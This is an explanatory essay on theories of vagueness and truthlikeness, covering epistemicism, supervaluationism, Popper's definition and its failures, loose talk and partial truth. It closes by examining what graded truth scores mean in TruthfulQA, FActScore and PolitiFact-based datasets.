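Many critics doubt that anything in our use of "tall" could fix a boundary to the half centimetre. Speakers agree about man 0 and man 100, hesitate over man 50, and have never adopted a rule for the middle of the line. Weatherson agrees with Burgess that epistemicists need a theory of how a word like "rich" gets a precise meaning when the facts about use don't seem to supply one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, epistemicists reply that critics overestimate the role of decisions in fixing meaning, since words acquire much of their meaning by default. That may be so, but it doesn't explain how the default boundary came to be at man 43. Weatherson adds that the epistemicists' opponents also need a theory of how use determines content.

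Oddly, we also rarely treat the boundary as an ordinary unknown fact. We readily accept that some lottery ticket will win although we can't say which, but few people feel that way about the last tall man. Hartry Field denies that a rational person could fear having just passed the threshold into old age. An epistemicist can reply that if you bet against each pair of neighbours being the boundary, you must lose once, since man 0 is tall and man 100 isn't, so you should give each pair some small probability. But this assumes that every bet has a winner, and anyone who rejects bivalence will deny that.

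### Supervaluationism

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Suppose we introduce a word for numbers and stipulate only that it applies to those above 15 and doesn't apply to those below 13. We have not decided whether it applies to 14, and no hidden fact settles the question. We could complete the definition in several ways without contradicting what we stipulated, and each fully precise version is called an admissible precisification.

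On Fine's theory, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, and false if it is false on every one. Otherwise it is neither true nor false, which is called a truth-value gap. However we sharpen "red", the tomato halfway between orange and red counts as either red or not red, so "it is red or it is not red" is true. But "it is red" and "it is not red" are each true on some precisifications and false on others, so neither part of the true sentence is true.

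Fine's best argument for the theory is that borderline statements can be logically connected. If a blob is on the border between pink and red and is also borderline small, "It is pink and red" is false, because no precisification makes one shade both, but "It is pink and small" is only indefinite. Precisifications can therefore distinguish conjunctions to which fuzzy truth functions assign the same value, such as "red and red" and "red and not red" for the tomato.

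To work through the sorites, suppose that "tall" has 20 admissible precisifications. The last tall man is man 41 on the first, man 42 on the second, and so on up to man 60 on the twentieth. Then "man 30 is tall" is true, "man 80 is tall" is false and "man 50 is tall" is neither. "If man 50 is tall, then man 51 is tall" is false on one precisification and true on the other 19, so it is also neither. The general premise, that each man is tall if the man before him is, fails somewhere on every precisification, so it is false. "Some man is tall and the next man isn't" is true, although it isn't true of any particular pair.

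This last result is the most common reason for rejecting the theory. If "A or B" is true, we expect A to be true or B to be true, and if there is a last tall man, we expect there to be an answer to which man he is. Fine grants that the objection has force but thinks it depends on an ambiguity between "true on one precisification" and "true on all of them". He compares this to ordinary ambiguity. If John has gone fishing, "John went to the bank" is true if "bank" means a riverbank and false if it means a financial bank, but "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on either meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives Michael Tye's reply that such a sentence *would have been* true if we had disambiguated it, which is not the same as being true. The entry also questions whether it is honest to assert that there is a last tall man and then add that there isn't really a sharp threshold.

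Williamson's principle also conflicts with supervaluationism. A supervaluationist accepts "it is red or it is not red". Under the principle, "it is red" is true if the tomato is red, and "it is not red" is true if it isn't, so one of the two sentences is true and there is no gap. The supervaluationist therefore has to weaken the principle in the way Wright describes, and give up something many people regard as part of the meaning of "true".

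Wright rejects truth-value gaps. He argues that two competent speakers can disagree about whether the tomato is red without either being wrong, but both would be wrong if "it is red" and "it is not red" both lacked truth. He says instead that nothing has settled whether the tomato is red, which is compatible with either verdict. This describes ordinary disagreements about borderline cases better than supervaluationism does.

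Fine later gave up supervaluationism. Holliday (2024), in *Vagueness and the Connectives*, explains that on Fine's newer logic we can consistently say that man 0 is tall, that man 100 isn't, and that no tall man stands next to one who isn't. However, "red or not red" is no longer a law of this logic. Holliday also considers orthologic, which first arose in the study of quantum mechanics. It keeps "red or not red" as a law, but we can no longer infer from "man 0 is tall or not, and man 1 is tall or not, and so on" that some complete pattern of tall and not tall describes the line.

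### Counting precisifications

Since "man 50 is tall" is true on 11 of the 20 precisifications, we could give it a degree of 0.55. Man 45 is tall on 16 precisifications, so he is a better candidate for "tall". These degrees order the borderline cases, which plain supervaluationism does not do. The handbook chapter mentions this way of getting degrees from supervaluationism and cites work on comparatives by David Lewis (1970) and Hans Kamp (1975).

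| Sentence | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Share of precisifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 50 is tall | true or false, but unknowable | neither | 0.55 |
| If man 50 is tall, then man 51 is tall | true or false, but unknowable | neither | 0.95 |
| Man 50 is tall or he isn't | true | true | 1 |
| Each man is tall if the man before him is | false | false | 0 |
| Some man is tall and the next man isn't | true | true | 1 |

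These shares combine like probabilities, as Edgington's verities do, and not by the minimum rule. If there are infinitely many precisifications, simple counting doesn't work and we need a measure, which assigns weights to sets of precisifications so that the total is 1. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, draws a curve of this kind for "tall", with a threshold that varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 185 cm is above the threshold with probability 0.84. Nothing in English makes the standard deviation 5 cm rather than 4.5 cm, so this approach has the same false precision as fuzzy logic.

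The shares are probably not degrees of truth. By Fine's rule, a sentence with a share of 0.95 is no more true than one with 0.55, since neither sentence is true or false. The share measures how much of the range of admissible meanings supports the sentence. Calling it a degree of truth requires the further claim that a sentence is truer when it is true on more precisifications, which isn't part of supervaluationism. An epistemicist could use the same numbers as probabilities about where the hidden boundary lies.

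We also cannot turn support into truth by choosing a threshold. In the example, "man 0 is tall" has a share of 1, and every conditional has a share of at least 0.95. If we count every sentence with a share above 0.9 as true, then all 101 premises are true, and so is "man 100 is not tall". The paradox returns because these sentences cannot all be true together.

### Precisifications as voters

List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, study this problem in general. They borrow from the theory of judgment aggregation, which concerns how a court or a panel can combine its members' opinions into a single set of verdicts. Each precisification acts as a panel member who judges every sentence true or false in the classical way. List and colleagues then ask which rules for combining the verdicts meet five conditions:

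- The rule works for every possible combination of classical verdicts.
- Whatever follows logically from true sentences is also true.
- If all the precisifications agree on every sentence, the overall verdict is the one they agree on.
- The overall verdict on a sentence depends only on the individual verdicts on that sentence.
- Each precisification makes a difference in at least one possible case.

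Their main result is that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. Suppose there are three precisifications, and A is true on the first and second while B is true on the first and third. A and B each win by two votes to one, but the conjunction "A and B" loses because it is true only on the first.

The proof uses the idea of a sufficient group of precisifications, one large enough that a sentence is true overall if it is true on every member. If A is true on every member of one sufficient group and B is true on every member of another, "A and B" must be true overall, even if it is true only on the precisifications in both groups. So the overlap of two sufficient groups is also sufficient. Repeating this step gives a smallest sufficient group, which must include every precisification by the fifth condition. A sentence is therefore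 true overall only if it is true on all precisifications.

If we also insist on bivalence, no rule meets all the conditions. If we then drop the fifth condition, the only rules left are "dictatorships", in which one precisification settles everything. List and colleagues read this as the structure of epistemicism, which holds that one precisification is correct but we don't know which. This second result holds only when the number of precisifications is finite.

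The theorem shows that supervaluationism is not an arbitrary choice, but a critic can still reject one of the theorem's conditions. The fourth is the most open to challenge, because it prevents us from working out the status of "red or not red" from the status of its parts. List and colleagues note that without it, we could adopt a three-valued logic on which "red or not red" is neither true nor false for the tomato. This result suits people who expect a true disjunction to have a true part.

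### Gaps without vagueness

Fine points out that truth-value gaps can have sources other than vagueness, such as names that refer to nothing. Plurals are an everyday example. Suppose ten patients take a drug, and we count a patient as improved if their pain score falls by at least two points, so "improved" is precise. If all ten improve, "the patients improved" is true. If none do, it is false, and "the patients didn't improve" is true. But if five improve, both sentences seem wrong, and the natural reply to "Did the patients improve?" is "Half of them did."

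Linguists call this pattern homogeneity. It disappears if we add "all". When five improve, "all the patients improved" is plainly false and "not all the patients improved" is plainly true. Without "all", the negative sentence "the patients didn't improve" doesn't seem true. It ought to be true if, as a defender of bivalence could say, "the patients improved" means the same as "all the patients improved" and is false too.

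The rule for plurals resembles Fine's rule, with patients in place of precisifications. "The patients improved" is true if "improved" applies to every patient and false if it applies to none. If only some patients improved, the sentence is neither true nor false, and making "improved" more precise won't change that. The sentence can still be vague, since people often accept it when nine out of ten patients improved.

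### Yes-or-no labels

Suppose a form asks whether "man 50 is tall" is true or false. An epistemicist would say that one answer is correct but that nobody filling in the form can know which. A supervaluationist would say that neither is correct, and would say the same of "the patients improved" when half of them did. The form could offer "true" and "not true" instead, as long as nobody later reads "not true" as "false", because "man 50 is not tall" would also be "not true". On Wright's view, either "true" or "false" is permissible for man 50, so two people can disagree without either having been careless. Égré recounts that in 1907 the mathematician Émile Borel called questions about what counts as a heap "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer".

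## False statements that are close to the truth or true in part

Suppose Alan is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" isn't vague and is false on any theory of vagueness, but it is only a centimetre out. "Alan is tall" is vague, and a degree theorist might give it a fairly high degree of truth, although it tells us much less about his height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* uses this pair to distinguish closeness to the truth from degrees of truth. A false statement can be close to the truth, good enough for the purpose at hand, or true in part, and a defender of bivalence can accept this because the statement is still false.

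### Popper's definition of truthlikeness

Truthlikeness is how close a statement, true or false, comes to the whole truth about a matter. The solar system has eight planets, so "there are nine planets" is false but much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets". True statements also differ in truthlikeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that "there are between seven and nine planets" comes closer to the whole truth than "there are zero or more planets".

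The philosopher of science Karl Popper needed this idea because he thought that our scientific theories are probably all false but that science makes progress anyway. He wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity, even if false, is closer to the truth than Newton's. In a passage that *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes, Popper adds that he isn't offering a test for truthlikeness, and that there is no test for truth either.

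Popper did offer a definition, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He divided the logical consequences of a theory A into the true ones, its truth content $A_T$, and the false ones, its falsity content $A_F$. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if

$$B_T \subseteq A_T \quad \text{and} \quad A_F \subseteq B_F,$$

and at least one of the two pairs of sets is not equal. In words, A has every true consequence that B has and no false consequence that B lacks, and it does strictly better on at least one count.

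This works for true theories, where it ranks the more informative one higher. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that on this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Tichý's favourite example was the weather. Suppose it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, and count "cold", "dry" and "still" as the negations of these words. Let A be "it is cold, rainy and windy" and B be "it is cold, dry and still". A looks closer to the truth, but the definition can't rank it higher. The proof, which Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, give in general form, has two halves:

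- A has a true consequence that B lacks, "it is rainy". But A also entails the falsehood "it is cold", so it entails "it is cold and rainy", which is false. B doesn't entail this, because B doesn't entail that it is rainy. The extra truth has brought an extra falsehood with it.
- B has a false consequence that A lacks, "it is dry". B therefore entails "if it is cold, it is dry", which is true by the ordinary truth tables because it isn't cold. A doesn't entail this conditional, since A says that it is cold and would then also entail that it is dry. In avoiding a falsehood, A has lost a truth.

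The same construction works for any two false theories. If A entails a truth *a* that B doesn't, and *f* is any falsehood that A entails, then "*a* and *f*" is a falsehood that only A entails. If B entails a falsehood *g* that A doesn't, then "if *f* then *g*" is a truth that only B entails.

Counting consequences doesn't help either. We can build 256 logically distinct statements from the three weather words. Every complete but false description of the weather entails 128 of them, 64 true and 64 false, so A and B tie.

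A stronger false theory always has more true consequences than a weaker one, so comparing truth contents alone, as Popper was tempted to do, would let anyone improve a false theory by adding nonsense to it. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Later attempts to rescue the definition count only "relevant" consequences, such as "it is rainy" but not "if it is cold, it is dry".

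### Counting errors

Tichý proposed comparing the weather a statement describes with the actual weather and counting the differences. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" has one error, "cold, dry and windy" has two, and "cold, dry and still" has three. Ilkka Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie developed this likeness approach.

Counting errors needs a rule for statements that allow more than one possibility. "It is hot" allows four kinds of weather, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors. We could take the average, which is 1. Niiniluoto proposed averaging the smallest number of errors and the total, which gives (0 + 4)/2 = 2. On both measures, a lower score means the statement is closer to the truth.

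| Statement | Truth value | Average errors | Niiniluoto's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy and windy | true | 0 | 0 |
| hot and rainy | true | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cold, rainy and windy | false | 1 | 1 |
| hot | true | 1 | 2 |
| hot or not hot | true | 1.5 | 6 |
| cold and dry | false | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| cold, dry and still | false | 3 | 3 |

(The encyclopedia prints an average of 1.3 for "hot", apparently by mistake, since it also gives a sum of 4 over the four possibilities.)

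Both measures rate "cold, rainy and windy" as closer to the truth than "hot or not hot", which seems right because the second statement is true but says nothing about the weather. But each measure also gives an odd result. Niiniluoto's rates "cold, dry and still" as closer to the truth than "cold and dry", although it only adds another mistake. Averaging gives "hot or dry" and "hot or not hot" the same score, 1.5, but gives the weaker statement "hot or dry or windy" a better score of about 1.43, so making a true statement more informative can move it further from the truth.

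"There are 8 planets, or between 10 and 20" is true, and so is the stronger "there are 8, 19 or 20 planets". The second statement rules out only wrong answers, but they are the ones closest to 8, so the average error rises from 6.4 to 7.7. Popper would have rejected this result, but it may be acceptable. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner object that many rules of this kind for scoring statements are possible, and that there seems to be no objective way to choose among them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an exact score for every statement, but it doesn't affect the comparison between a complete description with one error and one with three.

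Error counts also show how truthlikeness differs from probability. Suppose the evidence gives "hot, rainy and windy" a probability of 0.7 and "cold, dry and still" a probability of 0.3. "Hot, rainy and still" is then certainly false, but it is one error away from the first possibility and two from the second, so its expected number of errors is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. "Cold, dry and still" might be true, but its expected number of errors is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Someone choosing between these two statements should therefore prefer "cold, dry and still" only if they want to be exactly right rather than nearly right.

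### Miller's objection

Miller argued that error counts depend on the words we choose. In his example, weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. A cold, dry day is therefore Minnesotan, and a cold, rainy day is not. "Hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" can describe all the same weather as "hot", "rainy" and "windy", but the error counts change.

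| Weather | Errors in the usual terms | In Miller's terms | Errors in Miller's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The best and worst of the false descriptions have changed places, although both are still false. We can't dismiss the new words as mere compounds of the old ones, because the old words can also be defined using the new ones. For example, "rainy" can be defined as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

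The most natural reply is that some descriptions are privileged because they pick out real similarities. Rain has causes and effects of its own, whereas "Minnesotan" groups hot, wet days with cold, dry ones, so a likeness theorist should count errors about rain but not errors about Minnesotan weather. This reply is convincing for the weather but harder to apply in physics, where classical mechanics can take either mass and position or mass and momentum as basic. It also implies that we can't estimate how close a theory is to the truth until we know which properties are real.

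Tichý replied that the two vocabularies don't express the same propositions. In the usual terms, "cold, rainy and windy" is one step from the truth, and its supposed translation is three steps away, so he concluded that they can't be translations of each other. A drawback of this view is that forecasters who used the two vocabularies to describe the same weather could not compare their forecasts.

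In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Raclavský accepts that closeness to the truth is relative to a set of basic concepts and compares this to measuring in metres or yards. A distance has a different number in each unit, so we convert two measurements to one unit before comparing them. But converting metres to yards never changes which of two guesses is closer, whereas changing the basic concepts in Miller's example does.

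Scientists do seem able to tell better predictions from worse ones. *Corroboration and uncertainty* (Eyre, 2024) attributes this to the margins of error in every measurement and prediction, and argues that the reversal disappears once we take them into account. This may explain why Miller's problem doesn't trouble working scientists. However, margins of error depend on our instruments and methods, and Popper wanted closeness to the truth to be independent of what anyone has measured so far.

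The reply about privileged descriptions seems the best of these. If it is right, truthlikeness is objective only where some ways of describing the subject really are better than others.

### Speaking loosely

In lectures published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin asked whether "France is hexagonal" is true or false. He thought it was good enough for a general but not for a geographer, and concluded that it is a rough description, neither true nor false.

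Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, takes a stricter view of such cases. If Mary arrived fifteen seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false, but it is close enough to the truth for most purposes, and complaining about it would be unreasonable. Lauer, in *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, gives the similar example of saying that five hundred people were at a rally when there were 489.

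This view makes it hard to explain what "exactly" adds. If "at three o'clock" already means the precise instant, "at exactly three o'clock" should mean the same, yet the two clearly differ somehow. Lasersohn answers that sentences using the two phrases are true in the same circumstances but allow different amounts of looseness. "Three o'clock" denotes one instant, and the context surrounds it with a "halo" of other times that differ from it only in ways that don't matter to the conversation. Loose speech is acceptable when the actual time falls within the halo. "Exactly" shrinks the halo without changing the denotation.

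Whether a false statement is close enough to the truth depends on the kind of error and the purpose at hand, as well as the size of the error. Suppose raiders are waiting for a town to fall asleep. "The townspeople are asleep" is close enough if a few insomniacs are awake at home, but not if the same number of people are standing guard. In a sleep experiment that one wakeful subject would ruin, "the subjects are asleep" allows no exceptions.

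Another view is that loose statements are literally true. *The Dynamics of Loose Talk* explains that "9 o'clock" might sometimes denote an interval, such as 8:55 to 9:05, so that someone who arrives at 9:02 does arrive at 9 o'clock. Against this kind of view, Lasersohn points out that "although the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake" sounds contradictory. If the first half were literally true despite a few exceptions, we should be able to mention the exceptions without contradicting ourselves. A defender of loose truth can reply that mentioning them makes them relevant and so raises the standard, which leaves the example as only moderate evidence for Lasersohn. Another difficulty for him is that he treats "the townspeople are asleep" as plainly false when half the town is awake, although it seems to be neither true nor false, like "the patients improved".

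Looseness is different from vagueness. "Three o'clock" has a precise meaning that we choose not to hold people to, while "tall" has no precise meaning. Lasersohn finds a sign of this difference in how adjectives combine with adverbs. "Very round" is fine but "very spherical" is odd, because "spherical" has no scale for "very" to apply to. "Perfectly spherical" is fine because "perfectly" only reduces how loosely the word is used.

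Scientists also rely on statements they know to be false. A review of the philosopher Catherine Elgin's book *True Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of astronomers who treat planets as point masses, with no size. Elgin's earlier article, also titled *True Enough* (2004), calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods". They are useful because they share certain features with the facts and make those features easier to see. She still counts them as false, but she doesn't think scientists will eventually do without them. In *True Enough* (2017), published on Imperfect Cognitions, she writes that scientists expect to replace current models with better models and not with "the unvarnished truth".

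A model can be "true enough" in Elgin's sense without being close to the truth. A model of the Earth's orbit that treats the Earth as a point is badly wrong about the Earth's size, since the Earth's diameter is over 12,000 km. The model is still true enough because the Earth's size makes very little difference to its orbit.

### Partly true

"Canberra is Australia's capital and its largest city" is false because Sydney is larger, but the part about the capital is true. Fuzzy logic doesn't capture this, because it gives the sentence a truth degree of 0, the same as a conjunction of two falsehoods.

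It is surprisingly hard to say what partial truth is. Plebani (2018) sets out three plausible conditions:

1. A conjunction with a true part is at least partly true.
2. If two statements are logically equivalent and one is partly true, so is the other.
3. Some statements are not even partly true.

A short proof, which Plebani credits to Kit Fine, shows that the conditions are inconsistent. The statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" should be completely false. It is logically equivalent to "Sydney is the capital of Australia, and either Sydney is the capital of Australia or kangaroos are marsupials", because the second half adds nothing to the first. The second half is true, since kangaroos are marsupials, so the longer statement is partly true by condition 1. By condition 2, the original statement is partly true as well. By the same argument, every false statement is partly true,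 which contradicts condition 3.

Plebani's solution draws on Stephen Yablo, who holds that a statement is partly true if it has a part that is wholly true, and that not everything a statement implies is part of it. In an example of Yablo's reported by 3:AM Magazine, "all crows are black" implies that all crows are black or on fire, but the second statement isn't part of the first. If every implication counted, every falsehood would be partly true. Popper's definition had a similar problem because it counted consequences such as "if it is cold, it is dry" just as much as "it is rainy".

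Someone who accepts Yablo's distinction can restrict condition 1 to genuine parts. "Either Sydney is the capital of Australia or kangaroos are marsupials" brings in a new subject, so it isn't part of the claim that Sydney is the capital, even when someone adds it after an "and". "Canberra is the capital" is a genuine part of the claim that Canberra is the capital and largest city. The restriction gives the right verdict in both cases, but it relies on what a statement is about, which is harder to define than logical consequence.

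### True but misleading

People also use "half-truth" for statements that are entirely true but leave a false impression. Suppose a factory was closed all last month, and its owner says only that nobody was injured there that month. Listeners assume that the owner has told them what they need to know, so they infer that people were working there safely.

To correct "Canberra is Australia's capital and its largest city", a speaker has to withdraw the claim that it is the largest city. The factory owner can keep the original statement and only has to add that the factory was closed. A fact-checker who asked only whether the owner's statement was true would have to pass it.

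## What a truth score between 0 and 1 can mean

A fact-checker unwilling to call the factory owner's statement either true or false might give it a score, such as 0.7. People use scores between 0 and 1 for at least five different quantities, so the number is less precise than it looks. Each row of the table gives an example in which one of these quantities is 0.7 and others are not.

| What 0.7 reports | Example | Other readings of the same example |
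|---|---|---|
| Degree of truth | "Man 30 is tall", in the even line of 101 men (he is 185 cm) | We know his height, so no fact is uncertain, and ten raters out of ten may answer "true" |
| Probability that a sharp claim is true | "The ball in this box is red", when it came at random from seven red balls and three blue ones | The ball is plainly red or plainly blue, so the degree of truth is 1 or 0 |
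| Closeness to the truth | "The bridge is exactly 130 m long", when it is 100 m and the score is 1 minus the relative error | The claim is false, and anyone who has measured the bridge gives it a probability of 0 |
| Share of true claims | A biography that makes ten claims, seven of them true | As one long conjunction, the biography is false |
| Agreement among raters | "Sydney is the capital of Australia", when seven people out of ten accept it | The claim is false, and anyone who has looked it up gives it a probability of 0 |

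If we pick a claim at random from the biography, the probability that it is true is also 0.7. But we learn little from this about whether a whole text is true. If each of ten claims independently has a 0.7 chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 3%.

### Degree of belief as expected truth value

Suppose a man from the line is standing behind a screen. He is equally likely to be man 0, who is tall to degree 1, or man 60, who is tall to degree 0.4. We don't know which man it is, and one of them is a borderline case, so how strongly should we believe that he is tall?

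Smith, the defender of fuzzy plurivaluationism, proposes that degree of belief is expected truth value. We multiply the sentence's degree of truth in each possible situation by the probability of that situation, and add up the results. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, gives the formula, which for situations $w_1$ to $w_n$ amounts to

$$b(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i)\, t_i(S)$$

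where $t_i(S)$ is the degree of truth of S in situation $w_i$. For the man behind the screen, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If we were certain that he was man 30, it would be 1 × 0.7, again 0.7. A 70% chance of man 0 and a 30% chance of man 100, who isn't tall at all, also gives 0.7.

These three states of mind differ in how our degree of belief changes when somebody removes the screen. If we were expecting man 0 or man 60, it moves to 1 or 0.4. If we were expecting man 0 or man 100, it moves to 1 or 0. If we already knew that it was man 30, it stays at 0.7.

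Smith wants a single number because he understands a degree of belief as the strength of a tendency to act. "Fido is dangerous" may be both vague and uncertain, but when Fido barks, you can't both back away slowly and run. Keefe seems right to answer that a single action doesn't have to come from a single tendency.

Keefe's main objection is that the formula uses actual degrees of truth when it should use the believer's own judgment of them. Under the formula, everyone who knows man 30's height must believe "he is tall" to degree 0.7. But Bob may apply "tall" more generously than Cam, and it is natural to say that Bob believes the sentence more strongly. This is a good objection to the formula as a description of what people believe, but it has less force if the formula is a standard for what they *should* believe, which is how Williams (2011) presents it in *Nicholas JJ Smith*.

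Williams objects that Smith's account requires partial confidence in some sentences that Smith's own logic classes as contradictions. If "man 50 is tall" is half true, then by the minimum rule so is "man 50 is tall and he isn't", and we should be 0.5 confident in it. But we normally take logic to require us to reject contradictions. Williams also points out that a degree of truth of 0.7 could call for something other than partial belief, such as a disposition to judge a man tall 70% of the time and not tall the rest. On that view, we would expect raters to disagree about sentences with intermediate degrees of truth.

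*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) argues against merging the two kinds of belief because two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can make different decisions. For example, a tailor who knows that man 30 is behind the screen can cut a coat for a man of 185 cm. A tailor who expects either man 0 (200 cm) or man 60 (170 cm) should wait, because a coat for 185 cm would fit neither. Both believe "he is tall" to degree 0.7. Smith could reply that the tailors decide differently because they have different beliefs about the man's height. That may rescue the theory, but someone who receives only the score of 0.7 still can't tell which tailor it came from.

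### TruthfulQA's thirteen labels

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The models it tested, such as GPT-3, are now outdated, but *OpenHalDet* still includes the questions. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even if astrologers believe it. They give each answer a truth score from 0 to 1, which they say we can interpret as the probability that the statement is true. But in a note on their examples, they say the scores "can capture partial truth".

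Human evaluators chose one of 13 labels for each answer, and a fixed table converted the label into a score. These are some of the labels:

| Label | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly true | 0.9 | A smashed mirror will shatter into a million pieces |
| No truth value | 0.5 | "No", in reply to "Why do veins appear blue?" |
| Contradiction | 0.49 | You should wash chicken before cooking it, but you shouldn't |
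| Sometimes true | 0.2 | A black cat that crosses your path will run away |
| Mixed true and false | 0.1 | Deep Blue was the first AI to beat a Go professional, when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |

Few of these numbers make sense as probabilities. The mirror answer gets 0.9 because it exaggerates, and no evidence about mirrors would move that score to 1 or 0. The cat answer gets 0.2 because only some cats run away. "No" gets 0.5 because it makes no claim about veins. Lin and colleagues fixed the scores before they evaluated any answers, which helps make the scoring consistent but doesn't give the numbers a common meaning.

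TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" scores 1.0. A model that gave this answer to every question would be perfectly truthful, which is why TruthfulQA scores informativeness separately.

For their main results, Lin and colleagues count any answer that scores 0.5 or more as true. This makes "No" a true answer to the question about veins, while the contradiction scores just below 0.5. The cut-off can hide large differences in average score. GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, had an average truth score of 0.586, and the smallest version of a model called UnifiedQA had 0.408, yet 58.1% and 58.0% of their answers counted as true. UnifiedQA's "true" answers can't have averaged more than 0.408/0.58, or about 0.70. The only possible scores of 0.5 or more are 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so at least about a third of those answers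 must have scored exactly 0.5.

### FActScore and the share of supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, avoid partial truth by splitting a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. They then mark each one as supported or not supported by a chosen source. If a text *y* contains the set of atomic facts $A_y$ and the source is C, its score is

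$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if C supports *a* and 0 otherwise. Sentences are too large for this purpose. In short biographies by ChatGPT, the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A strict standard would give 0 to a text with two thirds of its facts supported and to one with only a tenth. Min and colleagues also rejected a "partly supported" label, because its definition may be subjective and lead to low agreement. With atomic facts, two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the model.

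FActScore leaves refusals out of a model's average, whereas TruthfulQA scores them as fully truthful. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3% on FActScore, but only on the 85.8% of requests it answered.

The method rests on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source has no conflicting or overlapping information. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit them fairly well, but even there, people could dispute whether the source supports "she was a tall woman." Because all facts count equally, a biography with nine correct facts and an invented murder conviction scores 0.9. The score also depends on how finely we divide the text. If the birthplace is right and the year is wrong, "born in Sydney in 1950" scores 0 as one fact and 0.5 as two.

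A fact marked "not supported" isn't always false. Min and colleagues looked at 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine. Five were subjective, and seven could be marked unsupported only after checking the whole Wikipedia page, often because the page didn't mention the matter. One of these was that a South Korean actor had given money to charities, which may well be true.

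### "Half true"

Fact-checkers rate mixed statements in named steps. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, has six: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and pants on fire (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*). The steps don't all measure the same thing. "Half true" covers partially accurate statements with key omissions, so the factory owner might get it for a statement that was true in every word. "Pants on fire" is for false claims that are also ridiculous, which needn't be further from the truth than other false claims. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, calls assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

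Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 PolitiFact statements into a dataset called LIAR, which keeps PolitiFact's six ratings but uses "barely true" for "mostly false". PolitiFact also rates whether politicians have changed position, and Wang merged "full flop", "half flip" and "no flip" into false, half true and true, respectively. Some of LIAR's "half true" labels may therefore record a partial change of position rather than how true a statement is.

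To check the labels, Wang reviewed a sample of PolitiFact's reports and agreed with their verdicts at a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But a reader who has seen the fact-checker's reasoning is likely to be persuaded by it. Independent checkers agree much less. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, by Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles and labeled each one true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, and kappa was 0.38. Facebook's algorithms had flagged these articles for checking, so they were probably harder than average.

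Fact-checkers agree more when the question is coarser. Markowitz and colleagues compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by Donald Trump, and found moderate agreement on how deceptive a statement was but nearly complete agreement on the basic verdict. The agreement on verdicts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the *Post*'s database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading.

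Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* They asked members of the public to rate 180 political statements on scales with 3, 6 or 101 levels, with ten people rating each statement on each scale. Their agreement was close to chance on all three scales, from 0.066 to 0.131 on a measure similar to kappa. The extra levels added little, and 23% of the ratings on the 101-level scale were exactly 0, 50 or 100. The crowd's average ratings rarely separated neighbouring PolitiFact categories but clearly separated the top three from the bottom three.

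This is a practical reason to reduce six labels to two, but researchers then have to decide where "half true" belongs. *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025) counts it as real news in its two-class test. Markowitz and colleagues grouped it with the lower ratings because it contains explicit elements of deception. *TELLER* (2024), which also uses LIAR, lists it in neither its true class nor its false class. The same classifier output for the same statement could therefore be counted as right in one experiment and wrong in another.

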